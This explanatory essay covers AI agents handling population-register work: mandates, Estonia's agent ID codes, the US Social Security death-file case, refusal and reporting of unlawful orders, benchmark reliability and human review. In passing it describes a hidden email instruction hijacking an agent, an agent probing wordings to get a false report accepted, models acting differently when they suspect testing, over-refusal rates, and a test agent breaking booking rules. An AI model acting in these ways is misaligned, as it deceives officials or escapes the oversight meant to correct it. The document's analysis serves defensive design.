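A citizen's agent is a program that the mother has chosen, perhaps from a company, and she is its principal. It may see whatever she may see in the register, and often much that the state shouldn't read, such as her email and bank balance. It should take her side and needn't volunteer facts that the law doesn't require from her. But it shouldn't lie for her, since a false report is just as unlawful when a program sends it.

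When two such agents meet, neither should treat the other's messages as instructions. Suppose a father's agent tells the Swedish Tax Agency's agent that the mother has agreed to joint custody and that the entry must go through today. Her agreement is a claim that the agency's agent has to check by looking for her signature, and the deadline is only a request. If the agency's agent asks for six months of bank statements to prove an address, the father's agent should ask him before sending more than the law requires. Otherwise the two agents could settle a matter in seconds without any person having looked at it.

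A citizen's agent could also easily submit 40 versions of the same false report to find out which wording is accepted. A clerk would soon recognise someone who kept coming back, but the authority's own agent would not if it starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones. The authority therefore has to keep refused requests on file and limit repeated attempts.

### How an agent proves its authority

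According to *Estonia to give AI agents their own ID numbers* (Stan, 2026), an agent acting for someone today usually logs in as that person, with access to everything they can access. The register's log then shows that a mother ordered an extract even if her agent did so without her knowledge.

Delegation gives an agent its own identity and a limited mandate. Estonians already delegate to each other this way. In *Built for Delegation*, Ilves (2026) describes an accountant who files a company's taxes under her own identity, using rights the company has granted her. Each mandate is a machine-readable record of who grants the authority, who receives it, what it covers and when it ends. Ilves, a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, counts at least 191 separate permissions for tax and customs reporting alone.

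Suppose the mother signs a mandate that is valid until 31 January. Her agent may order residence extracts for her and her daughter, and may prepare a change of address but not submit it. When the agent contacts the register, ordinary software makes four checks:

1. Which agent is this? The register sends a random number, and the agent's software signs it in the same way as an authority signs a digital certificate. Because the number is new each time, a recording of an earlier exchange is useless.
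2. For whom is it acting? The mandate names the mother and carries her digital signature.
3. What may it do? The register compares the request with the mandate and with the mother's own rights, since she can't pass on a right that she doesn't have.
4. Is the mandate still valid? The register checks the end date and whether she has withdrawn it.

| Request from the agent | Does the register accept it? |
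|---|---|
| The daughter's extract, on 10 January | Yes |
| The neighbour's extract, on 10 January | No, the mother has no right to it |
| Submitting a change of address | No, the agent may only prepare one |
| The daughter's extract, on 1 February | No, the mandate has ended |

If the agent passes part of the job to a second agent, the second mandate must not be wider than the first.

The four checks show that the agent stayed within its powers, but not that the mother wanted this particular extract. If a hidden instruction in an email makes the agent order the extract and forward it to a stranger, the request still passes them all. A narrow mandate limits the damage, because the stranger gets one document instead of the mother's whole file.

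Delegation also depends on the register being correct. The third check relies on the custody entry, so an error there could let the wrong parent appoint an agent for the child. A mandate normally ends when the person who gave it dies, so an unrecorded death could leave an agent acting for a dead person for years. If the register wrongly lists Maria Holm as dead, her agent loses its mandate just when she needs the agent to file a complaint. An authority should therefore investigate a complaint that a living person is listed as dead, even if the agent that sent it no longer has a valid mandate.

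### Estonia's identity numbers for agents

Estonia wants to extend its delegation system to agents. On 17 June 2026, Prime Minister Kristen Michal backed his AI advisory board's proposal for "AI ID codes", according to the Government of Estonia's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026). An agent with such a code could act for a person, company or organisation within set limits. For example, it might be allowed only to view data, prepare a document or act up to a certain sum of money.

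Ilves describes a system of numbers for AI agents in Estonia that would give the agents no rights of their own, though some headlines announced that the country was granting bots legal rights. He stresses that he is not speaking for the government. The number would look like an ordinary personal code, but would probably begin with 9 and be kept in a separate register. It would be linked to a person, who could connect one or more agents to it and replace the software without asking for a new number.

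Connecting several agents to one number is convenient for the owner but makes mistakes harder to investigate. If an owner connects five agents to one number, a log that contains only that number won't show which agent ordered the wrong extract. The log also needs to identify the agent and its version.

Delovye Vedomosti, a Russian-language business newspaper in Estonia, reported on 19 October that the government had given other public bodies only 12 days to comment on the bill, and that practitioners, public bodies and lawyers had already criticised it. A week later, Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reported a narrower plan, under which only individuals could register an agent at first, and only one each.

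The sharpest criticism came from Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital state. In 11 pages of comments, it called the bill incomplete, contradictory and possibly dangerous. Arne Ansper, a development manager there, said that registering an agent doesn't make it secure. He said the agent also needs a way to log in and sign that is about as strong as an Estonian ID card, and that giving an agent broad powers with a weaker one could lower security overall. The State Chancellery approved the draft by the deadline, but no ministry did. The responsible minister, Liina Vahtras, replied that the codes would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name and would not give agents identities of their own.

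Ansper's objection seems right, and her reply deals more with the headlines about robot rights than with that objection. An Estonian personal code isn't secret and gives no access by itself, and the same should be true of an agent's number. The protection comes from the keys and mandates attached to the number.

The cabinet approved the bill on 12 November, according to *Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026). The bill would amend the Public Information Act, so parliament has to pass it. Delovye Vedomosti reported that supporters called the plan a bold step and critics called it a PR stunt.

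Another proposed amendment to the same act would expand Estonia's data tracker from 22 databases to about 300, according to Daily Baltic's *Estonia moves to expand data tracker to 300 databases* (2026). The tracker shows people which state bodies have viewed their records. The justice and digital affairs minister, Liisa Pakosta, said it had helped to uncover several cases of misuse and a cyberattack. If it also showed which agent had read an entry, and under whose mandate, a woman could find out that a former partner's agent had looked up her address.

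### The American death file

An order can be unlawful even when the agent has verified who sent it. The hardest case is when a superior with the power to instruct the agent tells it to record something false. Human officials in the United States received such orders in 2025, but none of the accounts mentions an AI agent.

The Social Security Administration (SSA) keeps a file on everyone who has ever had a Social Security number. It also keeps the Death Master File, which other authorities, banks and employers use to check whether someone is alive. Living people sometimes end up on it by mistake, but in April 2025 some were added deliberately.

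According to *Trump officials planned to mark 2.7 million living people as dead*, a Washington Post report reprinted in the Daily Herald, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem sent the Social Security Administration (SSA) two memos in early April 2025 asking it to prevent suspected terrorists who were in the country illegally from using Social Security numbers. The SSA also received a list of about 6,100 people, and someone in its chief information officer's office assigned them dates of death. Some of them later went to SSA offices to prove that they were alive, and the agency restored their records.

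The agency's statements support this. Leland Dudek, its acting commissioner at the time, told the newspaper that he had heard concerns about the legality and had therefore renamed the file, replacing "death" with "ineligible". He argued that being dead is one way of being ineligible. Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported Trump administration pushes Social Security Administration to misclassify immigrants as dead* quotes the SSA's July 2025 reply to a records request. The agency wrote that it had updated its records in early June so that this group "would no longer appear as deceased". It instead listed about 6,300 noncitizens as "unverified" in a system that banks use to check Social Security numbers.

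The evidence for a much larger plan comes mainly from a sworn declaration by Jeremiah Schofield, a senior executive who had worked at the SSA for 25 years. In the declaration, which became public in June 2026, he alleges that Homeland Security sent a second list in late April 2025, with 2.7 million people to be marked as dead. He and a deputy looked up 25 of them. The newspaper says in one place that all 25 were alive and in another that many were. They included US citizens, permanent residents, teenagers and a widow on survivor benefits.

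A letter by the Democratic senators Blumenthal and Warren (2026) includes the disclosure by Schofield's lawyers. According to the disclosure, the agency's own lawyers advised that the order was illegal, and Schofield refused to carry it out. He also describes a call with Jon Koval, who had worked at the SSA for DOGE, Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, before moving to Homeland Security. Schofield says Koval said the people listed would either have their lives ruined and leave the country, or go to a Social Security office and be detained. Koval didn't respond to the newspaper's requests for comment, and Homeland Security didn't answer its questions about the plan. Another person contributed to the disclosure anonymously, but nobody else has confirmed Schofield's account on the record.

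The SSA says it did not add the 2.7 million names. On 10 June 2026, a congressman asked its commissioner, Frank Bisignano, whether the agency had "knowingly" added living people to the file. Bisignano answered that it was not doing so, had not done so since he arrived, and had no plans to start, according to FedScoop's *SSA hasn’t marked living people as dead in database, commissioner says* (2026).

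This denial is consistent with the other evidence, since Bisignano took office in May 2025, after the April entries, and Schofield describes a plan without claiming that anyone carried it out. The commissioner's answer doesn't settle whether Homeland Security asked for the 2.7 million entries. It also doesn't account for the month or so when the agency, under his leadership, still listed the earlier group as dead.

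### Why an agent should refuse

A bank freezes an account because it believes the customer has died. If the state also records living people as dead because it wants them to leave, the bank can no longer tell whether a recorded death is real. It may then demand further proof after real deaths, which would burden widows.

The people affected also can't defend themselves in time. In passages of the declaration that Blumenthal and Warren quote, Schofield says that living people marked as dead immediately lose access to bank accounts, credit cards and benefits, and can't legally work. To correct the record, they have to visit an office, where he says officials expected to catch them. Even without arrests, the agency could not have corrected so many records quickly. If each correction took a clerk one hour, 2.7 million corrections would take 1,500 clerks a year.

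Replacing staff with software also removes people who might object. Schofield, for example, checked a sample, asked the lawyers and refused. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) warn of "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to their principal and willing to break the law for them. An official who falsifies records risks prison or dismissal, but neither threat works on a program. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore argue that developers should design agents to refuse seriously unlawful acts, and that this matters most for agents with government power.

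The American case only partly supports the idea that clerks protect people from unlawful orders. While Schofield and his team were looking for a legal way to meet Homeland Security's request, a colleague entered the 6,100 dates. A superior can keep asking human staff until someone agrees. Copies of one agent tend to react alike, so if the agent reliably refused, asking another copy would not help, but if it complied, it would do so in every office.

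Seeing that this order was wrong wouldn't have taken much legal skill. If the 25 people were a random sample and all were alive, Schofield could be 95 percent confident that at least 89 percent of the people on the list, or 2.4 million, were alive. An agent with access to the same databases could make that check in minutes.

### When software overrules a government

Civil servants answer to ministers, who answer to voters. A clerk who refuses an order has to defend the refusal to a superior or a court, and may lose. An agent's refusal comes from how a company trained it, and the company may be foreign, as in Ukraine, where Diia.AI runs on Google's Gemini. If a new parliament changed the nationality law, a model trained on the old law might refuse lawful orders. The government would then need the supplier's help to carry out the policy it was elected on.

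An agent also has little information about the law and the context behind an entry, and some entries that look false are lawful. A court can declare a man dead after he has been missing for years, even if nobody has found a body. Swedish law lets a person under serious threat live under fictitious personal data, and officials can hardly explain why to every program that handles the file. An agent that refused every entry its evidence contradicted could endanger the person this law protects.

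An agent that refuses orders it judges unlawful would probably refuse far more lawful orders than unlawful ones. Suppose one order in 10,000 is unlawful, and the agent refuses 90 percent of unlawful orders and 1 percent of lawful ones. It would refuse about 101 of every 10,000 orders, and on average fewer than one of those would be unlawful, so officials would soon override its refusals without reading them.

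These are good reasons not to instruct an agent to refuse whatever looks illegal. They are weaker reasons against a narrow rule, such as refusing to enter a death without either a death report or a court's declaration. The agent doesn't need an opinion on immigration policy to apply that rule, and the rule would still let it enter the death of a missing person whom a court has declared dead.

### Refusing and reporting

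An agent has several options between obeying and flatly refusing. It could obey and keep a complete log, which is reasonable if somebody can still reverse the result, as when a manager tells it to process one group of cases before another. A log would have done little for the 6,100 people, whose accounts could have been frozen before anyone read it.

The agent could also insist on a written order. Germany's Federal Civil Service Act has a similar procedure for human officials, who must raise any doubts about an order's lawfulness with their superior and then with the next one up. If both confirm the order, the official must carry it out and is no longer personally responsible, unless doing so would violate human dignity or recognisably be a crime.

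An order that names the responsible official and the legal basis would at least leave evidence. According to the whistleblower disclosure, SSA staff learned of their meetings with DOGE orally and got no calendar invitations, so their calendars don't show the meetings. But a confirmation from the same leadership isn't much of a check, since Dudek knew about the legal concerns and responded by changing the file's name.

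The best of these options is for the agent to refuse and report the order to a named official designated by law. The agent leaves the entries as they are, tells the person who gave the order that it has refused, and sends the official the order and its reasons for refusing. If the agent has misunderstood, for example because a court has approved a protected identity, the official can approve the entry the same day.

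The agent's report should go to someone whom the official giving the order can't dismiss, such as a parliamentary ombudsman or a judge. Schofield told the Washington Post that his boss, Doris Diaz, shared his worries and abruptly left the agency within two weeks. Schofield's lawyers took the disclosure to senators after reports of political interference in the offices of inspectors general, the US government's internal watchdogs.

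The agent shouldn't look for other recipients if it dislikes the answer, because someone could use a forged order to trick it into sending a list of immigrants to a journalist or a foreign state. It also shouldn't pretend to comply, work slowly on purpose or lock officials out, because a government can't correct a refusal it doesn't know about.

An agent should refuse to make the false entry, not to carry out the policy behind it. If a government wants to stop certain people from using their numbers, parliament can create a status that openly does this, with notice and a right of appeal. An agent would have to apply that status even if it was harsh, though it could report the harm, as in the example of the Dutch mother who owed 50 times her shortfall. Labelling someone "unverified" at least doesn't record them as dead, but it could hurt them just as much if banks refuse everyone with that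 label.

The agent also has to judge an entry by what downstream users will conclude from it. A bank still read the file as a list of the dead even though it was called "ineligible".

### What developers tell their models

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, sets out how its Claude models should behave. It names three kinds of principal, the parties whose instructions Claude should give weight to: Anthropic, the operators who build services on the model, and the users who talk to it. A register authority that built a service on Claude would be an operator. Claude should normally follow an operator's reasonable instructions without being given reasons, much as an employee would, but it can decline as a conscientious objector. The constitution says that people who seized power illegitimately used to need many others to cooperate, and it asks Claude to see itself as one of those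 "many hands" and refuse to help. Under the constitution, legitimacy depends partly on whether those in power act openly and remain subject to courts and elections.

The constitution has a few absolute prohibitions, but they concern extreme cases such as helping to seize control of a whole society. An instruction to record 6,100 living people as dead would probably fall outside them, leaving the decision to the model's judgement. The constitution also says that operators can't use Claude for illegal actions against its users. The people falsely recorded as dead would usually not be users, because they never talk to the agent, so only the constitution's broader principles on harm and honesty would protect them.

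For now, Anthropic wants Claude to practically rule out reporting misconduct to outsiders without permission, because it doesn't consider the model's judgement good enough. Claude could still report to an official whom the authority had designated in advance.

OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. The February 2025 edition said models should not engage in illegal activity, but also should not act as enforcers of the law, for example by whistleblowing. Under these rules, a model would refuse an illegal order but not report it, unless the authority had set up a reporting channel. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, the foundation being faithfulness to human intent. It says models should serve what people value, within firm limits set by OpenAI and under human oversight, and should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest sign of what people value. An order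 to falsify a register can be a misleading sign, because the official who types it may want something that the law forbids.

A state can't rely on these documents alone. Anthropic's constitution covers its general models, not necessarily versions made for special purposes, and anyone can retrain a model with openly available weights so that it stops refusing. The register needs its own safeguards, such as ordinary software that rejects any death entry without a death report or court declaration, and a cap on bulk changes. Setting these rules in the register also answers much of the democratic objection, because parliament makes them and can repeal them in public. But they have to apply to every route into the database. The 6,100 dates of death came from inside the chief information officer's office, and a check that covered only the agent would not have stopped them.

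## Testing an agent and reviewing its work

A check in the register can reject a death entry that has no supporting death report, but it cannot detect a wrong flat number in an otherwise ordinary change of address. To limit such errors, an authority has to measure how often an agent is wrong before relying on it, and keep checking its work afterwards.

### What average accuracy hides

Swedish residents' addresses change about 1.46 million times a year. An agent that handled 99 percent of these changes correctly would get about 14,600 wrong a year, or 40 a day.

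An average also doesn't show whom the errors affect. Two agents could both be right 99 percent of the time, even if one makes mistakes at random and the other fails whenever a name has several spellings. The second would fail the same people each time they moved, but once somebody noticed the pattern, the office could send their cases to a clerk. It couldn't do that for the first agent's mistakes, because nobody can predict them.

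In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. They measured how consistently an agent performs, how well it copes with small changes such as a new date format, whether it can tell when it is likely to fail, and how much harm its violations do. They left harm out of the overall score because some errors are far worse than others, and an average can hide a rare catastrophe.

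Even a separate safety score can look reassuring when an agent has broken rules. *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a results page from Princeton HAL, gives GPT-5.5 a safety score of 0.96 out of 1 on a test in which agents serve airline customers. GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 6.4 percent of tasks, with an average severity of 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is medium and 1 is high. The safety score is 1 minus the product of those two figures, which is about 0.04.

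### Succeeding every time

An agent that succeeds 95 percent of the time completes eight independent trials without a failure only about 66 percent of the time (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66). The eight trials could be a family's dealings with the register over ten years, or eight steps in one case that must all go right.

*τ-bench* (2024), the original version of the airline test, introduced a measure for this called pass^k, the chance that all *k* attempts at the same task succeed. Suppose an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts. Of the 45 possible pairs of attempts, 28 contain only successes, so pass^2 is 62 percent. Programmers often use a more lenient measure, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, which is 98 percent for two attempts here. That measure suits code, because a programmer can try several versions and keep the one that works, but it doesn't suit a register office, which can't record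 a death twice and keep the better result.

The same agent can treat identical requests differently. In the *τ²-Bench* airline test run by the AI marketplace OpenRouter, the small, older model GPT-4o mini cancelled a booking against the rules. In another run, it refused the same request.

Failures are seldom fully independent, though. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested 16 models three times on 555 tasks involving customer records. The best, Gemini 3.8 Flash, succeeded 85.5 percent of the time on average. If all tasks had been equally hard and the attempts independent, it would have passed 63 percent of them all three times. It passed 78 percent, because its failures clustered on certain tasks. In a register, that clustering would make the agent more predictable, but someone whose case it got wrong would gain little by asking it to try again.

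### How well agents change databases

The best-known public benchmarks for agents don't use a population register. The closest ones have an agent change a fictional company's records under written rules, then compare the final database with the correct one. The agent normally fails a task if any required change is missing or wrong.

These were the leading scores in late 2026:

| What the agent works on | Leading models | Tasks passed |
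|---|---|---|
| Customer records in nine fields of business (CRM-Agent-Bench, first run) | Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.6, 82.7 and 82.0 percent |
| Airline bookings (τ²-Bench, 20 November) | GPT-5.1, Qwen3.5 397B | 80.0 and 79.5 percent |
| Bank accounts (τ³-Banking, early December) | Qwen3.8 Max, Grok 4.6, Muse Spark 1.3 | 51.3, 50.7 and 50.5 percent |
| Office systems such as personnel and IT (EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA, early December) | Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 51.1, 50.4 and 50.1 percent |

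The banking test is the most like work in a register office, because the agent must first find the relevant rules among about 700 documents. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) introduced the test in March. The best model passed 25.5 percent of the tasks, and no model passed more than 13.4 percent four times in a row. Even when given the right documents, the best model passed only 39.7 percent, so finding the rules was only part of the difficulty. The later scores in the *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, are about twice as high, though the two set-ups may differ.

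Progress on the office test has been slower. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched its version in July, Claude Fable 5 led with 51 percent. It still led in December, even against newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA Benchmark*. Newer models can also do worse than older ones. In OpenRouter's airline results for 29 October, the older GPT-5.1 scored 77.1 percent, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 75.2 percent and GPT-6 Astra at 68.0 percent. GPT-5.1's own score rose to 80.0 percent within three weeks, so small gaps between models mean little.

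An agent can fail a test because the test itself has errors. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known problems, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks. Passing a test can also be weak evidence that an agent works well. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) found that the functions for updating patient records in one medical benchmark changed nothing. When the right response is to refuse, OpenRouter's checker passes any agent that doesn't change the database, including one that ignores every customer.

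A register office that builds its own test should grade the entries the agent makes in the register, not its reply. In one run that Banerjee and colleagues describe, the agent charged a customer twice. Its reply, its choice of actions and their order all passed, and the error showed only in a doubled balance of loyalty points. In 650 of 6,432 runs where graders also judged the reply, the reply passed but the task failed, most often because the agent had left out a required step.

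Agents can also obey every prohibition without finishing the task. On tasks with explicit prohibitions, the agents respected all of them in 91 percent of the runs but completed the whole task in only 67 percent. An agent in a register office could avoid every forbidden entry and still leave out the children when registering their mother.

Most of these tasks take several steps, so an agent would probably do better on a plain change of address. The office has to measure the difference on its own cases.

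### The rule of three

If an agent's true error rate is *p*, the chance that it handles *n* random cases without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5 percent when *n* is about 3/*p*, so an agent that handles that many cases without an error very probably has an error rate below *p*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) recommends the same rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication.

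| Error rate to rule out | Cases that must pass without an error | Wrong address changes a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 300 | 14,600 |
| 0.1 percent | 3,000 | 1,460 |
| 0.01 percent | 30,000 | 146 |

Small demonstrations prove very little. An agent that is wrong 1 percent of the time has a 37 percent chance of getting through 100 cases without a mistake. Showing that the error rate is below 0.01 percent takes about 30,000 cases if the agent makes no errors, and about 47,000 if it makes one.

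The test cases must be a random sample of the office's real cases. Running the same 300 cases 100 times would show how consistent the agent is, but not how it would handle other cases. The office also needs correct answers to compare with the agent's, but its clerks' old decisions contain errors. If 1 percent of those decisions are wrong, the office can't measure an error rate of 0.01 percent until someone has examined every case where the agent disagrees with them. Even then, it will miss the cases where the agent and the old decision are wrong in the same way.

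### Rare cases and suspicious models

A random sample contains few unusual cases. Suppose 1 in 1,000 movers has a protected address. A sample of 30,000 movers would include about 30 such people. If the agent handled all 30 correctly, its error rate for this group could still be almost 10 percent. The office would need about 300 such cases to show that the rate is below 1 percent, and it would have to seek them out. It should do the same for groups that are hard to match, such as twins.

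Another reason to sample contested cases separately is that they may have no answer key, for example when two parents disagree about where their daughter lives. Several officials could decide each case independently to show how often they agree. The agent should get credit for recognising the dispute and passing it to a clerk, not for guessing what most of the officials would say.

Some models also write in their reasoning that a situation looks like a test. Invented names, an empty case history or an unusually neat conflict between two documents could all give it away. If a model is more careful with cases that look like tests, 30,000 perfect test results don't show that it will do as well on real cases in the register office. This needn't involve any intent to deceive, since training may have taught the model to behave differently in situations that look like tests.

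It is hard to remove every clue that a case is a test, so the office should also check the agent's work on live cases. If the agent makes far more errors there than in the test, the test result is of little use, whether the agent suspected it was being tested or the test cases were unrealistic.

### Does human approval catch errors?

The obvious safeguard is for a clerk to approve every proposed entry. At two minutes each, the 1.46 million Swedish address changes would take about 48,700 hours a year, or about 30 full-time staff. A national agency could afford that if the clerks caught most of the errors, so the safeguard depends on their accuracy as well as its cost.

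A clerk who approves one change every two minutes gets through 240 in an eight-hour day. If one proposal in 1,000 is wrong, the clerk meets an error about once every four days. It is hard to stay alert through so many correct proposals, and it gets harder as the agent makes fewer errors.

Clerks also reject correct proposals. Suppose 1 percent of proposals are wrong, and clerks catch half of these but also reject 1 percent of the correct ones. They would prevent 7,300 errors a year and delay about 14,450 people whose moves were in order. That may be acceptable, since a delay is usually less harmful than a wrong entry.

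Experiments show that people often follow wrong advice from a computer, even after training. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI diagnosed six written cases each, with optional advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. These doctors averaged about 73 percent, compared with 85 percent for the others.

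Looking for more information doesn't necessarily help people catch an AI system's mistakes. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people judged answers from a system that they knew was usually, but not always, right. In one, they searched the web and became more confident in the system's answers, even the wrong ones. In the other, seeing arguments for both possible answers made them more accurate when the system was wrong. A clerk might similarly do better if the agent showed the two most likely records side by side instead of only its choice.

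Some of the evidence is more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies in which people relied too much on automated advice and four in which they didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and good reason to hurry. When experts did tasks from their own jobs, over-reliance was much weaker or absent. Register clerks are experts doing their own jobs, which is a point in favour of approval, but a clerk with 240 cases a day and a backlog also has good reason to hurry.

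In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), participants made parole decisions with AI recommendations that varied in how biased they were. The experiment measured over-reliance by how often participants agreed with the AI. But people should usually agree with an AI that is usually right, so frequent agreement can be a good sign. A register office would learn more by measuring the share of wrong proposals that its clerks reject.

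Reviewers' habits can also change over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a study of judges in Kentucky who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and later drifted back towards their old practice. A trial in the first month would not have shown that drift. The same work lists what reviewers need: a clear right to overrule the system, training that includes cases known to be wrong, no penalty for working more slowly when they overrule it, and information about the system's confidence and limits. The Dutch caseworkers lacked such information and never learned why the risk model had picked a case.

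### Five ways to arrange review

A register office doesn't have to choose between approving every entry and approving none. The table assumes two minutes per case and an agent that gets 1 percent of address changes wrong:

| Arrangement | Clerk hours a year | Main use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every case | 48,700 | Stopping errors before they take effect | Attention fades |
| Check a random 1 percent | 490 | Measuring the error rate | Misses 99 percent of the errors |
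| Check the least certain 5 percent | 2,400 | Finding more errors per hour | Misses confident mistakes |
| Add known errors to the clerks' work | 490, if 1 percent of cases are planted | Measuring how many errors clerks catch | Planted errors may be easier to spot |
| Run the agent beside staff, without effect | Normal work, plus each disagreement | Testing on real cases without risk | Doesn't test how clerks react to proposals |

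Checking only the cases an agent is unsure about is efficient only if the agent tends to be less confident when it is wrong. Princeton HAL measures this on the airline test, where GPT-5.5 scores 0.72. This means that when one completed task and one failed task are picked at random, GPT-5.5 was more confident about the completed one 72 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

Suppose an agent in a register did equally well, and its confidence scores followed two overlapping bell curves, one for correct entries and one for wrong ones. The least certain 5 percent of cases would then contain about a fifth of the errors, and the least certain 20 percent about half. This is much better than random checking, but with 14,600 errors a year, checking 5 percent would still miss more than 11,000. The office therefore also needs to check a random sample of the cases the agent was sure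 about, just as the Swedish Tax Agency would need to check some of its automatic approvals.

*Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI testing in public services, argues that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers. Even a large, skilled team of clerks can't correct a register entry that nobody sends them.

Planted errors show whether the clerks are checking. The office might add one wrong proposal to every hundred, such as a move to a flat that doesn't match the lease. A clerk would see two or three a day and about 100 in eight weeks. If the clerks catch 70 percent of the planted errors and have found 700 real ones, there were probably about 1,000 real errors, of which 300 got through. This estimate works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones. Ordinary software must also keep every planted error out of the register, including any a clerk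 approves.

The office should tell clerks that it tests their reviews of the agent's work. It shouldn't use the results to punish individuals, or clerks may start rejecting anything unusual. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for testing agents in drug development, likewise treats human review as a safeguard that needs testing.

A second agent could do some of the reviewing, but two agents often fail on the same cases. In the first run of CRM-Agent-Bench, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each failed 104 of the 555 tasks. If their failures had been independent, any two models would have shared about 19. The two OpenAI models shared 65, and each shared 50 with Claude. A model from another company would therefore be a somewhat better reviewer, but its failures would still be far from independent of the first agent's.

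Residents can also catch errors, because they know things about their home that a clerk can't see on a screen. The Swedish letters that ask people whether someone is really moving in with them stopped 12,878 suspected wrong registrations in 2024, according to Fastighetstidningen. No AI agent was involved.

### From proposals to write access

An authority can move an agent towards write access in stages, separately for each type of entry:

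1. The agent works on old cases whose outcomes officials have checked again.
2. It runs beside the staff on live cases. The clerks don't see its answers, and a third person examines each disagreement.
3. It prepares proposed entries, and clerks decide. Planted errors measure how many mistakes the clerks catch.
4. It writes a small number of entries a day, with a cap, random checks and a tested way to undo them. The office raises the cap only if the results hold, much as HMRC restarted its enquiries at 50 a week.

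The second stage can be short for common events. Sweden has about 28,000 address changes a week, so 30,000 cases would take about eight days. A longer trial would also cover seasonal changes, such as students moving in August. The stage may never end for rare events, because a register that receives 300 foreign adoptions a year would take a century to reach 30,000 cases. With so few cases, no test could show an error rate below 0.01 percent, so the agent should keep preparing proposals.

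The office should decide before each stage what result would be good enough, or it will be tempted to accept whatever it gets. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting minimum results before the runs begin and keeping the measures separate instead of combining them into one score. It also recommends reporting how severe the errors were and how long it took to return to a safe state. A register office could set one limit for all address changes and a separate limit for each group that is hard to match, and stop the trial after a single false death entry.

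A record of approvals is weak evidence on its own that an agent is accurate. Suppose clerks accept 99.9 percent of an agent's proposals and every rejection is right. If planted errors show that the clerks catch only 20 percent of mistakes, the agent is wrong in about 0.5 percent of cases, five times the rejection rate.

A fair standard also takes into account how often people are wrong. If clerks working alone make errors in 0.5 percent of address changes and the agent in 0.1 percent, keeping the agent out would lead to 5,840 more errors a year. The choice between having clerks approve the agent's proposals and letting it write to the register directly is closer. If clerks would catch half of the agent's errors, approving every change would prevent 730 wrong addresses a year and take about 67 hours of work for each one prevented. Those hours might do more good if spent on the backlog of reported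 errors. For death entries, it would be well worth spending 67 hours to spare someone what happened to Maria Holm.

The case for giving an agent write access is strongest when five conditions hold: the agent makes no more errors than the clerks do, human approval catches few of the errors that remain, the office can undo an entry before it does much harm, no group has a much higher error rate than the rest, and a fixed rule couldn't do the job. The last condition excludes many simple changes of address, which a fixed rule can handle.

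Permission should lapse when the system changes. *Beyond accuracy* repeated an unchanged test about five months later, using a model name that didn't specify the exact version, so it couldn't separate the effects of different settings from changes over time. A register office should contract for a fixed version and return to the second stage whenever the supplier replaces the model or someone rewrites the agent's instructions. The agent should also go back automatically to making proposals if the random checks find more errors than the limit allows, so that no manager has to argue for the change while a backlog is growing.

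## How a person gets a wrong entry corrected

Random checks catch only some of the mistakes that an agent and its reviewers let through. The person affected often discovers the rest, usually because a payment has stopped or a bank has frozen an account. They then have to reach someone who can help, prove that the entry is wrong, get the register changed, and make sure that other offices correct their copies and pay what they owe. All of this is harder for a living person whom the register lists as dead, because every office that looks her up sees a record of her death.

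### Finding out

Adrienne Wells-Chapman was in hospital recovering from congestive heart failure when she learned that the Social Security Administration (SSA) had recorded her as dead, according to WSB-TV's *Atlanta woman says Social Security Administration mistakenly declared her dead* (2026). She lost her benefits and incurred tens of thousands of dollars in medical bills, WSOC-TV's *Woman loses benefits after Social Security mistakenly declares her dead* (2026) reports. A false death entry at the SSA stops both the pension and Medicare, the public health insurance for older and disabled Americans. Kiplinger's *What Happens When Social Security Thinks You're Dead?* puts the number of people affected at up to 12,000 a year.

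The best figures on false death records come from *Beneficiaries Incorrectly Recorded as Deceased* (2026), an audit completed in June by the Office of the Inspector General of the US Social Security Administration (SSA). The SSA recorded 5.6 million deaths in 2025 and found that 12,504 of those records were wrong (0.22 percent, or about 34 a day). The audit doesn't mention AI agents. The errors it describes come from staff who type the wrong Social Security number when entering a genuine death report, and from false reports by relatives, banks and other authorities.

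The true rate could be higher, because the count includes only errors the agency has found. About 3 million people die in the United States each year, so many of the 5.6 million entries probably concern earlier deaths. If all the errors were in entries for recent deaths, about 0.4 percent of those entries would be wrong. The auditors don't say whether the 12,504 errors include entries for the roughly 6,100 people whom officials deliberately listed as dead in April 2025. If they do, almost half of the wrong entries were intentional.

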